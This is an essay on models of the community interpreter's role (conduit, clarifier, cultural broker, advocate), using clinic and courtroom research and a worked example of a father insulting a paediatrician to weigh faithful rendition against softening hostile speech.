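# Conduit, cultural broker and advocate: models of the interpreter's role, and which one an AI translator follows when it softens hostile speech

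## An interpreter between two parties

Community interpreting takes place between individuals and public services such as hospitals, schools, welfare offices and the police. The individual does not speak the language of the service, so an interpreter renders what each side says for the other. Interpreters work with live speech or signing, whereas translators work with written text. The two people who want to talk to each other are called the primary parties, and the interpreter's version of what one of them has just said is called a rendition.

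Interpreters, their trainers and the researchers who study them have argued for decades about how much an interpreter may do beyond translating. Some think interpreters should pass on every word and do nothing more, while others think they should also explain, or take the side of the weaker party. Developers of AI translators now face a similar question, because their systems also have to handle insults between the people they translate for.

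### Community and conference interpreting

Community interpreters use some of the same techniques as interpreters in a conference booth. Hertog, in *Community interpreting*, points out that they also take notes and render long stretches of speech, for instance when an asylum seeker tells their story, and that they whisper simultaneous renditions in court or at a parents' evening. According to Hertog, the two jobs differ in setting and working arrangements. The community interpreter's setting is usually private and sometimes painful or antagonistic. The interpreter works in both directions, copes with everything from officialese to slang, and mostly works alone.

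Ozolins, in *Descriptions of Interpreting and Their Ethical Consequences*, borrows the linguist Cecilia Wadensjö's distinction between monologic and dialogic interpreting. In monologic work the interpreter renders a mostly uninterrupted speech, usually at some distance from the listeners and often over a sound system. In dialogic work the interpreter is usually in the room with both parties, or increasingly on the telephone or a video link, and has to translate the conversation while helping to decide whose turn it is and what to do when two people talk at once. Ozolins adds that the distinction applies to tasks and not to people, since a conference interpreter may also interpret a conversation between two delegates.

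The parties to a community encounter are rarely equals. In *Interpreting for Public Services and the Community*, Vyzas bases an account of the field partly on the power asymmetry between public service professionals and their clients. A doctor knows how the hospital works and what usually happens next, but a parent who has recently arrived in the country may know neither, and may be able to find out only through the interpreter.

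Time pressure makes all of this harder. A translator can read a text to the end, look things up and correct a draft. *Neutrality in Translation and Interpretation*, a study of the role focused on American Sign Language, notes that an interpreter, by contrast, has to settle on a meaning quickly, often without knowing where the speaker is heading, and rarely gets to review a rendition before the other party hears it. An interpreter who hears an insult has perhaps a couple of seconds to decide how to handle it.

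The name of the field implies a view of the interpreter's role. In 1990 Britain's Institute of Linguists chose "public service interpreting", according to Ozolins, partly because people associated "community interpreting" with untrained helpers who also did other jobs. But the London Interpreting Project, an activist group, liked the older term because to them it implied advocacy and a commitment to the interpreter's own community, though most people who do the work just call themselves interpreters.

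### Four roles

Trainers of medical interpreters in the United States commonly distinguish four roles. A conduit passes on everything the parties say and adds nothing. A clarifier also checks or explains words that one party may misunderstand. A cultural broker also explains customs and assumptions that the parties do not share. An advocate acts to protect or support one party.

The University of Illinois' *Role of the Interpreter* (2010), a handout for bilingual interpreters, shows how trainers can turn these labels into instructions. It makes the conduit the interpreter's primary role. A conduit speaks in the first person, saying "my back hurts" for a patient instead of "she says her back hurts", and reflects the speaker's tone, volume and inflection. To clarify something, the interpreter first signals for permission to intervene, then asks the speaker to explain instead of explaining it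 alone. As a cultural broker, the interpreter might tell a doctor about a home remedy without judging it.

The profession disagrees most about advocacy. Ozolins reports that American health interpreting bodies, including the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, list "patient advocate" among the interpreter's roles, while the American code for court interpreters forbids advocacy and Australia's general code discourages it.

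### Where the roles came from

The best-known analysis of the conduit image comes from outside interpreting. In *The conduit metaphor*, Reddy (1979) collected the phrases that English speakers use for communication and argued that they both reflect and largely determine how people think about it. People say that they "got the idea across" or "put it into words", or that a letter had "nothing in it". In these phrases, a thought is an object and a sentence is the container that carries it to someone else, who only has to unpack it. Reddy thought this habit did real damage. As the linguist Grady explains it, the metaphor gives too much responsibility to the speaker and too little to the listener, and so makes people passive about understanding one another.

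Reddy wrote about communication in general, but the conduit metaphor is even more tempting when an interpreter stands between the parties. The interpreter seems to take a thought out of a container in one language and put it, unchanged, into a container in the other. On this view, an interpreter can make mistakes but has no real decisions to make.

Researchers had been treating interpreters in much this way since the 1950s. *Neutrality in Translation and Interpretation* surveys studies that measured how fast speech can reach an interpreter, how far interpreters lag behind the speaker, and what they leave out when overloaded. One researcher put the ideal input at roughly 95 to 120 words a minute, and a later experiment supported that estimate. Another study found that interpreters who follow too closely make false starts, while those who lag too far behind leave more out. We can learn a good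 deal from such work about how much of a speech gets through, but very little about what happens when someone loses their temper in a consulting room.

In *The problem with definitions, descriptions, and the role metaphors of interpreters*, first published in 1993, Roy (2002) criticized the interpreting profession itself. Roy traced the images that American sign language interpreters had used for their own role, and argued that these images had left the profession with beliefs that rested on an unexamined idea of the interpreter as a conduit.

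The earliest model of the interpreter's role was the helper. Before sign language interpreters had a professional organisation, most were deaf people's hearing friends and relatives, who advised and directed them as well as interpreting. Fitzmaurice, in *The Realistic Role Metaphor for Educational Interpreters*, quotes Roy on the underlying attitude that deaf people could not manage their own affairs without such help. As interpreters professionalised, they went to the opposite extreme and described themselves as machines or conduits, rendering everything verbatim and taking no responsibility for how the conversation went. Roy complained that this image also let them disown the consequences.

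Problems followed, partly over who was responsible for poor interpretations and partly because clients came to think badly of interpreters. The profession then began to speak of the "communication facilitator", an expert who also manages turn-taking and the practicalities of being understood. Roy saw little change, since the facilitator was still a channel, though a more skilled one. The last model was the bilingual-bicultural specialist, whose job includes attending to the situation and the two cultures, so the role closely resembles that of the cultural broker in American clinics.

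Roy had her own evidence that the channel picture was wrong. *Neutrality in Translation and Interpretation* describes her study of a meeting between a university student and a professor, with an interpreter working between American Sign Language and English. When the student and professor talked over each other, the interpreter sometimes took control of the conversation, sometimes held part of a message back for later, and sometimes interpreted neither of them. Each of these actions affected what reached the other person, and when. Roy concluded that the interpreter is an active third participant in the event. The study covers only one meeting, but it is hard to describe the interpreter's actions there as anything other than decisions.

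Older models of the interpreter's role remained in use after newer ones appeared. Wilcox and Shaffer (2005), in *Towards a cognitive model of interpreting*, still thought it necessary to argue that the conduit model is a naive view of the complicated communication between deaf and hearing people. In Fitzmaurice's research on American schools, administrators regard interpreters as conduits for sound, while teachers want someone who works as part of the team. Interpreters of spoken languages have had a similar argument. Llewellyn-Jones and Lee (2009), in *The 'Role' of the Community/Public Service Interpreter*, quote a report of a 1995 conference in Ontario where one camp wanted interpreters strictly to transfer language and the other wanted them to fight the racism and poor service their clients met.

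Each of Roy's images describes what an interpreter is, and one after another they shaped the profession. The same interpreter, however, can take on all four clinical roles in a single appointment, acting as a conduit and then, a minute later, as a cultural broker.

### Who is speaking when an interpreter speaks

If the interpreter is a participant, the sociologist Erving Goffman's work from 1979 offers a way to ask what sort. Goffman divided "the speaker" into several positions that one person usually holds at once. The EMCA Wiki, a reference site for researchers who study conversation, lists three. The animator produces the words, and the author chooses them. The third is the person whose beliefs or feelings the words express or, as Goodwin (2004) puts it in *Participation*, the party socially responsible for what is said. Goffman called this person the "principal", but writers on AI use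 that word for someone whose instructions a system acts on, so "responsible party" is less ambiguous.

In ordinary talk one person fills all three positions. But when a press officer reads out a statement that a lawyer drafted for a company's board, the press officer is the animator, the lawyer is the author and the board is the responsible party.

An interpreter is the animator, like the press officer, but also shares the authorship with the speaker. On the conduit view, the interpreter is only the animator. Yet when a Turkish-speaking father talks to a doctor in a clinic, the interpreter chooses every English word the doctor hears, and could have chosen others. *Neutrality in Translation and Interpretation* quotes the interpreting scholar Danica Seleskovitch, who held that words with an exact equivalent in another language are the exception. Sometimes the grammar alone forces a choice.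 An interpreter working from a language without gendered pronouns into one that has them must ask whether the person is a man or a woman, or guess, or wait and risk falling behind. Neither party can see how much of the authorship is the interpreter's.

Everyone agrees that the father answers for his own opinions, but the interpreter also has things to say, which makes it harder to settle who is responsible for what is said. An interpreter may say "I am in pain" for a patient and then, in the same voice and possibly the same breath, "I didn't catch that" for themselves. Interpreters call this stepping out: speaking openly for oneself instead of rendering a party's words. According to *Roles, Models and WorldViews*, interpreters often say they need to "step out of role" to clear something up or to show that they are speaking as themselves. Many trainers add a rule of transparency, which requires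 that both parties learn whatever the interpreter says on their own behalf.

Llewellyn-Jones and Lee dislike talk of interpreters stepping out of role because, they argue, nobody can step out of being human. They suspect that interpreters have used the idea of a role to avoid responsibility for their own decisions. In support, they quote the interpreting scholar Sandra Hale's summary of a 2002 study by Rosenberg, in which the interpreter in face-to-face, three-way exchanges produced something other than a direct rendition more than half of the time. Much of that was routine, such as a repetition or a small signal of attention, but an account in which interpreters only voice other people's words still leaves out much of what they say.

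### A father, a paediatrician and five responses

These distinctions affect how an interpreter handles hostile speech. In an invented example, a father has brought his small son to a hospital clinic. Halfway through the appointment, he tells the paediatrician through an interpreter, "You are an idiot, and you are not touching my son again." The interpreter could respond in at least five ways.

1. Full rendition: the interpreter says, with something of the father's force, "You are an idiot, and you are not touching my son again."
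2. Softened rendition: "He is unhappy and would prefer another doctor."
3. Reported speech: "He says you are an idiot, and that you are not touching his son again."
4. Full rendition with an open comment: the interpreter gives the full rendition and then adds, "This is the interpreter speaking: the word he used is a little milder in his language than 'idiot' is in English", and tells the father about the comment too.
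5. Refusal: "I am not willing to interpret that."

A conduit gives the full rendition. The father is then responsible for what he said, and the doctor can answer him directly. But this is unpleasant for the interpreter, who has to call the doctor an idiot in the first person and trust the doctor to remember that the opinion is the father's.

Reported speech eases that discomfort without losing any content. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a story in which a woman called Ann quotes her husband Don. Ann is the animator and Don is the author, whom she holds responsible for the remark while taking her own stance on it. An interpreter who begins with "He says" is in Ann's position. The father becomes a character in the interpreter's sentence rather than a speaker, and the doctor may well reply to the interpreter ("Tell him that...") instead of to the father. This is one drawback of giving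 up the first person, which a conduit in the Illinois sense would not do.

When the interpreter comments openly, both parties can tell the father's words from the interpreter's. The comment could be wrong or unwelcome, but the doctor knows it came from the interpreter and can ask about it.

After hearing the softened rendition, the doctor is wrong about who is responsible for what was said. The doctor assumes the father wants to see another doctor, but the father expressed no such wish. The interpreter added it, so strictly speaking the doctor has heard a view that nobody in the room holds.

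The father both insults the doctor and withdraws permission to touch his child, and the loss of the second in translation matters more. "Would prefer another doctor" turns his refusal of consent into a preference, which a doctor may reasonably weigh against other things. If no colleague is free until the afternoon, the doctor might apologise, promise to be quick and carry on with the examination. The doctor would then be acting in good faith but handling the child against his father's express instruction, and the father would think the doctor had heard "no" and ignored it.

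An interpreter could have softened the insult and kept the refusal: "He is very angry with you, and he does not allow you to touch his son again." Someone who holds strictly to the conduit role would still object to the softening, but the doctor would know to stop. How much harm softening does therefore depends on which part of the message the interpreter softens, and in a quarrel a speaker can say the insult and the refusal in the same sentence.

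Refusing to interpret looks more principled but has a similar defect. The doctor learns that the father said something the interpreter found unacceptable and can ask what it was, but doesn't know that consent has been withdrawn until somebody answers. If the interpreter silently drops the sentence, the doctor doesn't even know to ask.

The primary parties have few ways to detect any of this. Llewellyn-Jones and Lee report that deaf clients often try to lip-read their interpreters to check the interpretation for accuracy. A father who knows no English cannot do even that. In the example, he would find out about the softening only when the doctor went on with the examination.

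## The interpreter as conduit

Writers on health care interpreting discuss the conduit more than any other role. Bhalla, Iltis and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting in healthcare*, searched the literature for ethical problems that trained interpreters face. Of the 112 publications they kept, 101 discussed the conduit, 58 the cultural broker and 53 the patient advocate. Most of the publications raised the concern that an interpreter who acts strictly as a conduit cannot also act as a cultural broker or patient advocate.

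People who work with interpreters still ask for a conduit. In the interviews for *Semi-professional language mediators in patient-provider interactions in Germany*, every interviewee mentioned at least one of the conduit's qualities, such as neutrality or accuracy.

### What a conduit has to do

*National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), from the US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), lists the conduit's duties in detail. The council drew up the standards after holding focus groups and surveying 632 interpreters and 141 other people. The standards on accuracy are meant to let each party know precisely what the other has said. Interpreters therefore render everything said, including remarks that seem redundant, irrelevant or rude, without adding, omitting or substituting anything.

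The interpreter also matches the speaker's style, tone and register (how formal or coarse the speech is). If a doctor uses a technical term that the patient may not know, the interpreter keeps it but can ask the doctor to rephrase. The interpreter doesn't give advice either. If a patient asks the interpreter "Would you have the operation?", the surgeon should answer. NCIHC doesn't expect interpreters to be only conduits, since other standards in the same document cover cultural misunderstandings and advocacy.

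*Addressing the Needs of Migrant Workers in ICUs in Singapore* includes a table of dos and don'ts for interpreters. They should speak in the first person, avoid side conversations with either party, and not let their own discomfort alter the content. The Singapore advice on technical terms is the opposite of the American advice. Interpreters should put medical language into lay terms, for instance by telling a family that a breathing tube goes into the patient's mouth instead of talking about intubation. This is probably kinder to a frightened family, but the interpreter then has to decide what a medical term means.

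Tone causes more trouble than vocabulary. One physician in the German interviews wanted the interpreter to bring in no emotions and to leave nothing out. Taken literally, these requests conflict whenever a patient is angry, because an interpreter who renders a furious sentence in a pleasant, level voice leaves out the anger, which is part of what the patient is conveying.

In NCIHC's *Core Values*, part of a draft revision of its code of ethics, fidelity to a message means conveying its tone, humour, irony and emotion as well as its meaning. Interpreters must keep their own feelings out of the message. NCIHC warns them in particular against omitting or distorting a message because it offends them, and adds that they may do this without noticing.

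An interpreter's ability to catch tone depends partly on the equipment. NCIHC's *Supplements* to the draft remind readers that interpreters on the telephone cannot see the speakers, and that those on a video link usually see less than they would in the room.

### The same words or the same force

Doctors who want a conduit often ask for word-for-word translation. In interviews in several Canadian cities, one health professional reported telling interpreters not to "change one iota".

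An interpreter who obeyed that instruction would sometimes mislead people. Hale's *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research* gives an example from Cooke's work with Aboriginal witnesses in Australia. A lawyer asked, "But the old man didn't go in the boat, did he?" and the witness answered "Yes". He was agreeing that the old man did not go, but most English speakers would think he was contradicting the lawyer, so the interpreter had to interrupt to tell the court what he meant. Speakers of several other languages answer negative questions in the same way. Hale explains that interpreters working between such a language and English have to reword the question so that the answer is understood correctly.

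Hale therefore wants interpreters to accurately convey what speakers mean and how forcefully they mean it, rather than their individual words. The idea comes from speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed to describe what people do by speaking. A remark has a point, such as refusing an offer, and a force, since a speaker can refuse gently or with contempt. It also has an effect on the listener. An accurate interpreter looks for words that preserve all three in the other language, so that the listener reacts much as a listener to the original would have.

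One of Hale's examples resembles the case of the father and the paediatrician. In an exchange that Mason and Stewart analysed, an Italian-speaking man told his daughter, who was interpreting, to call the other party an idiot. She said, "My father won't accept your offer." Hale grants that the daughter kept the point, since the insult was an indirect way of refusing the offer. But most of the force was lost, and the other party, who might have replied with an insult, heard a civil refusal. The father told his daughter off for it. Dropping only the abuse is about the least harmful way to soften a message, but Hale still counts her rendition as inaccurate.

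Sometimes an interpreter has to add a word to be accurate. At the O.J. Simpson trial, a lawyer pressed Rosa Lopez, a Spanish-speaking witness, about whether she had made a travel reservation. She retorted that she was not going to call at one in the morning. The interpreter had her say that she could not call at that hour because no airline would be open, which turned a dig at the lawyer into a helpful explanation. Hale reports that Mason and Stewart thought the English needed the word "hardly", as in "I'm hardly going to phone at one in the morning", although nothing in the Spanish corresponds to it.

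Sometimes an accurate rendition leaves something out. An English-speaking lawyer can express sarcastic disbelief with a tag question spoken with falling intonation, as in "You went straight home, did you?" According to Hale, any Spanish tag would turn this into a sincere question, so a better rendition drops the tag and begins with *Así que* ("So").

Two interpreters can both think of themselves as conduits and still disagree about how to translate an insult. Suppose again that the father's word for the doctor is a little milder than "idiot". A literal-minded interpreter will use "idiot" because it is the dictionary equivalent, while one who follows Hale will look for a milder English word. The second interpreter isn't softening the insult, because the milder word is as rude as the original. But this makes real softening harder to catch, because an interpreter who tones an insult down can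 sincerely believe they have matched its force, and nobody else in the room knows enough to disagree.

### Why pass everything on?

One argument for the conduit model is that people should be in charge of what they say. Garcia Beyaert (2015) calls this communicative autonomy, meaning that each party is responsible for and in control of their own communication. A father who insults his son's doctor may be making a mistake, but he is entitled to make it. He might want the doctor to be shaken. He might also regret the remark a minute later, and his apology will only make sense to the doctor if the interpreter relayed the insult.

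*Dealing with legal terminology in court interpreting* quotes a similar description from Hale, in which the court interpreter tries to put someone who speaks no English in as nearly as possible the same position as someone who does. An English speaker and an official can be rude to each other with no one in between to soften it.

The parties also learn about each other from how they speak. Hale describes experiments in which O'Barr and colleagues played testimony to mock jurors. The jurors found a witness who hesitated, hedged and used fillers less credible, competent and intelligent than one who gave the same evidence without them. Interpreters can add or remove these features without meaning to. In one of Berk-Seligson's recordings from American courts, a defendant said in Spanish, "It's a small house," and the interpreter said, "Well, it's a small house."

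Hale tested how much an interpreter's changes to a witness's style matter, using testimony from four Spanish-speaking witnesses in Australia. Spanish speakers rated the original recordings. English speakers rated three English versions: the court interpreter's, a polished version without the hesitations and hedges, and a version that copied the witness's style as closely as possible. They rated the polished version clearly higher than any other. Three of the four court interpreters had also improved their witness's standing, and the fourth had damaged it. The close copy got almost the same ratings from English speakers as the original got from Spanish speakers. Jurors who hear a polished version are partly judging the interpreter without knowing it.

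The same thing can happen in a clinic. A mental health practitioner in the Canadian interviews said that the way patients take turns and answer questions can be an early sign of delusion. An interpreter who makes sense of a muddled answer may therefore hide a symptom. Similarly, if an interpreter makes a father sound calmer than he is, the doctor gets no warning that he is about to take the child home.

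A further argument is that interpreters see only part of what the parties are trying to do, so a well-meant change can undermine it. Hale quotes an exchange in which a defence lawyer asked, "What was his destination?" and the interpreter, trying to save time, replied that they had already translated that. The lawyer, who was repeating the question on purpose, as cross-examiners do, said, "Try again."

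NCIHC's draft includes a case about a surgeon who was brusque to the point of rudeness. The interpreter conveyed the tone and eventually asked the patient whether to say anything to the surgeon. The patient said no, because surgical skill was what mattered and the surgeon's lack of social skill did not bother the patient. An interpreter who had softened the surgeon's remarks from the start would have been solving a problem the patient did not have, and would have taken away the patient's chance to decide. The interpreter's question went beyond the conduit role, but it followed a faithful rendition rather than replacing it.

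Finally, the conduit model lets people who cannot check a translation at least know what rule the interpreter is following. In the Canadian interviews, the professionals who insisted on exact repetition were mostly those who had seldom worked with an interpreter or did not work in teams. One practitioner thought that professionals at first need control and want exact translation, later welcome warnings, for instance about a patient's religious diet, and eventually may trust the interpreter to explain some things to the patient alone. The sample was not representative, and the researchers presented this sequence as something still to test. If it is right, much of the demand for a conduit arises because professionals and interpreters do not know each other.

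### Counting errors in emergency departments

The main reason to forbid departures from the original is the damage they can do. The best numbers come from a 2012 study by Flores and colleagues, the subject of KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps*. Over 30 months, the researchers audiotaped 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Twenty visits had professional interpreters, 27 had ad hoc interpreters (usually relatives, friends or staff without training in interpreting), and 10 had no interpreter.

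The researchers listened for five kinds of error: omissions, additions, substitutions, editorial comments and "false fluency", in which someone invents a word, such as "ear-o" for the Spanish *oreja* (ear). They found 1,884 errors, or about 33 a visit, and judged that 18% could have had clinical consequences. The share was 12% for professional interpreters, 22% for ad hoc interpreters and 20% in visits without an interpreter.

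Training made a larger difference than professional status did. Professionals with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, compared with 33 for those with less, and 2% of their errors could have had clinical consequences, compared with 12%. Interpreters were not randomly assigned to training, so the better-trained group may already have been more able or more conscientious. Years of experience made no significant difference, which suggests that practice alone does not teach people to interpret accurately.

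These figures support the conduit's rule against casual changes, within limits. The researchers counted the consequences an error might have had, not actual injuries to children. They also measured interpreters against something like the conduit's standard, so an added sentence counts as an error even if it helped. Leaving out a medicine's dose and leaving out an insult would both count as omissions, so we cannot tell from the total number of errors how often a deliberate, kindly meant change does harm.

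### What interpreters do on the recordings

Researchers who record interpreters at work keep finding that they do more than the conduit's job. Wadensjö studied 20 encounters between Swedish and Russian speakers, some in court-like settings and others in community services, and found that the interpreters both translated and coordinated the conversation. She distinguished two ways of looking at such an encounter. A researcher can treat talk as text and compare each remark with its rendition to see what is missing or new. Or the researcher can treat talk as an activity that everyone present, including the interpreter, takes part in.

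When an interpreter says "Could you stop there for a moment?", a researcher who looks at the activity sees the interpreter preventing an omission, but one who looks only for text finds a sentence with no original, which is hard to classify as anything except an addition. *Communication Skills of Medical Interpreters* gives the textbook description of the job as "add or subtract nothing" and cites Wadensjö to argue that interpreters do more than relay words. NCIHC itself tells interpreters to ask speakers to pause or slow down, so even an interpreter who follows the accuracy standards perfectly is not literally a conduit.

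Larger studies of hospitals also found that interpreters do more than relay words. Angelelli recorded 392 encounters at a Californian hospital over 22 months and found that interpreters controlled the flow of talk, exercised power over the other people present and sometimes took over a participant's part in the conversation. Kaufert and Koolage spent 18 months with interpreters of Cree and Saulteaux in two Canadian hospitals. Within a single assignment, these interpreters might translate directly, then explain the patient's culture, then argue the patient's case.

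Interpreters' renditions also differ from the originals. Lawyers in cross-examination use leading questions, which suggest their own answer, to put pressure on a witness. Hale reports that Berk-Seligson found that one interpreter rendered half of 504 leading questions inaccurately. "You made a report about this incident, did you not?" became "Did you make a report of this incident?" Rigney examined 964 questions from the O.J. Simpson trial, also rendered by a single interpreter, and found some deviation in 40.4% of the Spanish versions. In Hale's own sample of 13 interpreters and 1,957 questions, the interpreters dropped tags such as "did you not?" about 52% of the time.

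Dropping a tag usually makes a question less hostile, so these interpreters were in effect softening the lawyers' speech, though they may not have meant to spare the witness. Hale thinks many did not know what tags were for, wanted to save the court's time, or could not find a Spanish equivalent. In some cases, as with the sarcastic tag, dropping it was also the right choice. A rendition can be gentler than the original just because the interpreter is attending to the content.

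Few researchers now defend the conduit model as a description of what interpreters do. Rudvin observes in *The cultural turn in Community Interpreting* that academic research has changed far more than professional organisations and training institutions, where the older approach to language is still common.

### Should interpreters stop trying?

A norm can be sound even if people often break it, so the fact that interpreters don't keep to the conduit norm is not enough reason to give it up. If researchers filmed a ward and found that the nurses skipped half of their hand-washing, nobody would conclude that nurses should wash their hands less. To use the recordings as evidence against the norm, a critic needs to show either that interpreters cannot follow it or that they do worse when they try.

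Interpreters can't fully follow the conduit model if it forbids them to take any part in the conversation, because they sometimes have to ask the doctor to repeat a mumbled word. They can do that and still render everything the doctor then says, so this part of the evidence counts against the image of the interpreter as a pipe, but not against the rule that interpreters must render everything.

Whether interpreters can reproduce both content and force is a harder question. Hale thinks other researchers have been too quick to say no. They tend to publish examples of bad interpreting, often without saying how typical the examples are or how much training the interpreters had. Many of the people they study are untrained, and some are barely bilingual. Because nobody has set out to study good interpreting, readers conclude that it doesn't exist. Hale points out that interpreters in the courtroom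 studies preserved the force of about half the difficult questions. Most of these interpreters had passed an examination, but they had little formal training.

Hale's experiment with the four witnesses gives this argument only limited support. It gives good reason to think that a rendition can affect listeners as the original does, but Hale prepared the close copy in advance, with time to get it right, while a court interpreter has a couple of seconds. The emergency department figures are more useful here because they come from live work. They suggest that trained interpreters get much closer to the standard but don't reach it, since even the best-trained group made a median of 12 errors.

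Some evidence suggests that trying to be a conduit can backfire. Bot analysed three groups, each with a therapist, a patient and an interpreter. Her results suggest that interpreters who try to follow the model may produce more divergent renditions and may make it harder for the therapist to repair a misunderstanding. This is probably because an interpreter who believes that good interpreters never speak up will be reluctant to admit missing a word. Three groups are far too few to settle this, but if the finding held up, it would count against the norm itself. The problem would also be fairly easy to fix by telling interpreters that they may interrupt.

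### "Yup, you're positive"

Some critics would object to the norm even if every interpreter could meet it. At a training session in Canada, a health interpreter described an appointment that still divided her colleagues. The patient had been in the country for less than a year and spoke almost no English. Her husband had died three weeks earlier. He had told her he had leukaemia, but someone at another clinic had since told her it was AIDS and taken a sample of her blood. The family doctor came in, picked up a printout and told her, "Yup, you're positive."

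The interpreter rendered this as "the tests are positive". She was afraid that the patient would otherwise go into shock and miss the doctor's explanation of treatment, and she felt that the small change gave the woman some distance without altering the meaning. The trainer reprimanded her. He said that an interpreter should repeat everything exactly and should ask what would happen if the patient were comfortable speaking English, in which case she would have heard the doctor's own words.

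Another interpreter who was at the session later wrote about the case and took the colleague's side, arguing that the trainer's test compares the widow with someone who doesn't exist. A woman who had grown up speaking English in Canada would probably also know how the health system worked, and would have found it easier to ask questions. Hearing only what an English speaker would hear therefore does not put the widow in the same position.

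The same writer argued that fidelity is one of several standards for judging translators. Others include how well the translator serves a client, whether the parties come to understand each other, and whether the translator does what people in that setting expect. In an example from the translation scholar Pym, an interpreter working after an earthquake in Turkey introduced German Red Cross workers as members of the "German Red Crescent" so that local people would let them reach the victims. The workers had not said this, but the local people correctly understood what they were there to do.

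Dysart-Gale objects to the conduit model's origins. She connects it with an older family of communication theories, which treat communication as moving information from one person to another and better techniques as the way to improve it. These theories take little account of who is talking, such as when one person is a busy professional and the other has just lost her husband. This helps explain why a trainer might look only at the words. The objection is a weaker argument against the rule itself, since sensible advice can come from an outdated theory.

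Hale's account of accuracy answers part of the critics' case. To preserve a remark's force, an interpreter has to consider who is speaking, to whom and in what circumstances, so the complaint about ignoring context applies to the trainer's version of the conduit and not to Hale's. She would also not object in principle to replacing "you" with "the tests" in a language where that was the normal way to give a result. But the interpreter made the change so that the patient would feel the doctor's abruptness less, and Hale and the critics disagree about whether that was a good reason.

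Here the softening seems to have done little harm, since the patient heard the result. But it left the doctor with no sign that his manner might be a problem, and he will presumably greet the next patient in the same way. A worse fault may be that "positive" usually means something good in everyday speech, so a bewildered patient could have misunderstood either rendition.

The interpreter could instead have told the doctor that his patient might not know what a positive test meant. Solomon proposed a general rule of this kind in 1997. Whenever a faithful rendition would cause a problem, the interpreter explains the problem to the practitioner and says what they would like to add, delete or change. The doctor can then object to the change. With two people watching her and waiting, the interpreter might have found explaining the problem much harder than adjusting a pronoun.

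American interpreters have not fully settled the argument in their own code either. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* says that interpreters should no longer see themselves as bound by strict rules, and should choose the action most likely to lead to the best outcome in the particular situation. The widow's interpreter reasoned this way. But under the NCIHC supplements to the same draft, interpreters still convey offensive content in full. Interpreters could therefore cite these documents both to defend and to criticise a colleague who softened a cruel remark out of concern for a patient.

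## The interpreter as clarifier and cultural broker

When the parties don't understand a faithful rendition, an interpreter can act as a clarifier and ask the doctor to explain a word, or act as a cultural broker and tell both parties that they may be misunderstanding each other. Either role is an alternative to carrying on regardless or quietly changing the message. American medical interpreters commonly learn when to take on these roles from a model of graded intervention, in which the interpreter is a conduit by default and does more only when the parties need it.

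### Intervening by degrees

Trainers often draw the model as a pyramid, which people in the field associate with the interpreter trainer Cynthia Roat. The conduit is at the base, since interpreters should spend most of their time there, and above it come the clarifier, the cultural broker and finally the advocate. Interpreters move up when a lower level isn't enough, and go back to being conduits as soon as they can. In a children's clinic, with invented wording, the levels might look like this:

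| Role | What prompts it | What the interpreter says | Who hears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduit | Nothing, as this is the default | "He has had a fever since Monday." | The doctor, as the father's own statement |
| Clarifier | The father looks blank at the word "allergy" | "The interpreter would like to ask you to explain what an allergy is." | The doctor, then the father in his language |
| Cultural broker | The doctor asks which treatment the father would prefer, and he seems to take this as a sign of ignorance | "The interpreter thinks there may be a misunderstanding about who usually chooses the treatment. You may want to ask him." | The doctor, then the father in his language |
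| Advocate | The doctor seems about to make a harmful mistake, and nobody has objected | "The interpreter is worried that something has gone wrong here." | The doctor, then the father in his language |

Above the base, interpreters call themselves "the interpreter" because "I" already belongs to whichever party they are rendering.

The California Healthcare Interpreting Association's standards allow for the upper levels of the pyramid even in their description of the conduit. In the passage Bhalla and colleagues quote, interpreters in this role listen, watch body language and convert the meaning of every message without "unnecessary" additions, deletions or changes, which implies that some changes are necessary. *Addressing the Needs of Migrant Workers in ICUs in Singapore* lists the association's ethical principles, which include accuracy and completeness but also cultural responsiveness.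 An interpreter can't always serve both at once, and the pyramid is a rough guide to how far to depart from a plain rendition.

Starting with the lowest role makes sense because the higher roles rely more on the interpreter's own judgement. A clarifier has to be right that somebody hasn't understood. A cultural broker also has to be right about why, and an advocate needs, in addition, some idea of what would be good for the person.

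Bhalla and colleagues discuss a patient who asks no questions and nods at everything, but whose body language suggests confusion. A conduit would say nothing. A cultural broker might decide that people in the patient's culture defer to doctors, and would step in to get the patient a better explanation. A clarifier, the level between these two in the pyramid, could tell the doctor that the last explanation may not have been clear. That would help whether the cause was deference, exhaustion or poor hearing, and the interpreter wouldn't have to guess about the patient's culture.

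The pyramid doesn't show interpreters how to recognise when a party needs more from them. Bhalla and colleagues report that interpreters have complained about the lack of guidance, and that some health professionals may take even a cultural explanation as a challenge to their authority. The researchers also found very little literature on which role patients would prefer.

### Explaining a word

Interpreters can translate many idioms without explaining them. *Linguistic and Cultural Challenges in Communication and Translation*, which deals with HIV prevention research, gives the example of telling someone not to worry about a blood test because "it's a piece of cake". An interpreter can say that the test is easy. *Bridging the Usability Gap* (2026), a paper on the design of machine interpreters, notes that human interpreters turn the Italian *In bocca al lupo* ("into the wolf's mouth") into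 "Good luck". A conduit who follows Hale can do this without interrupting anyone. The interpreter becomes a clarifier when no such equivalent exists, or when they don't know what the speaker meant.

Accounts of the role differ over who should explain unclear language. According to *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians*, clarifiers modify the patient's language so that the other side understands it, and explain terms that have no direct equivalent. In the Illinois handout, the interpreter instead asks the speaker to explain.

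A mediator interviewed for *Semi-professional language mediators in patient-provider interactions in Germany* explains unfamiliar ideas to patients himself. Doctors often ask his clients whether they are allergic to anything. Many of the Afghan teenagers he works with grew up in small villages and have never heard of an allergy, so he tells them about eating something and having a bad reaction to it. This can take a while, and the doctor begins to wonder whether the mediator is manipulating the conversation, so he then has to tell the doctor what he has been doing.

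The doctor's suspicion is understandable. A physician quoted by Bhalla and colleagues complained that some interpreters talk at length with the patient and then report only, "She said yes." Schwei, Guerrero and colleagues (2019), in *Physician perceptions of the types of roles interpreters play*, interviewed a doctor who noticed that about fifty words of instructions came out as ten. Doctors who don't speak the language can still compare lengths, but they can't tell from a long unexplained exchange whether the interpreter is clarifying a word or giving advice.

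The mediator could have avoided this by telling the doctor about the problem before explaining anything. The doctor might then have taken over the explanation, which would probably have been safer. If an interpreter improvised an explanation of allergies and mentioned only food, a boy who had once reacted badly to penicillin could truthfully answer no.

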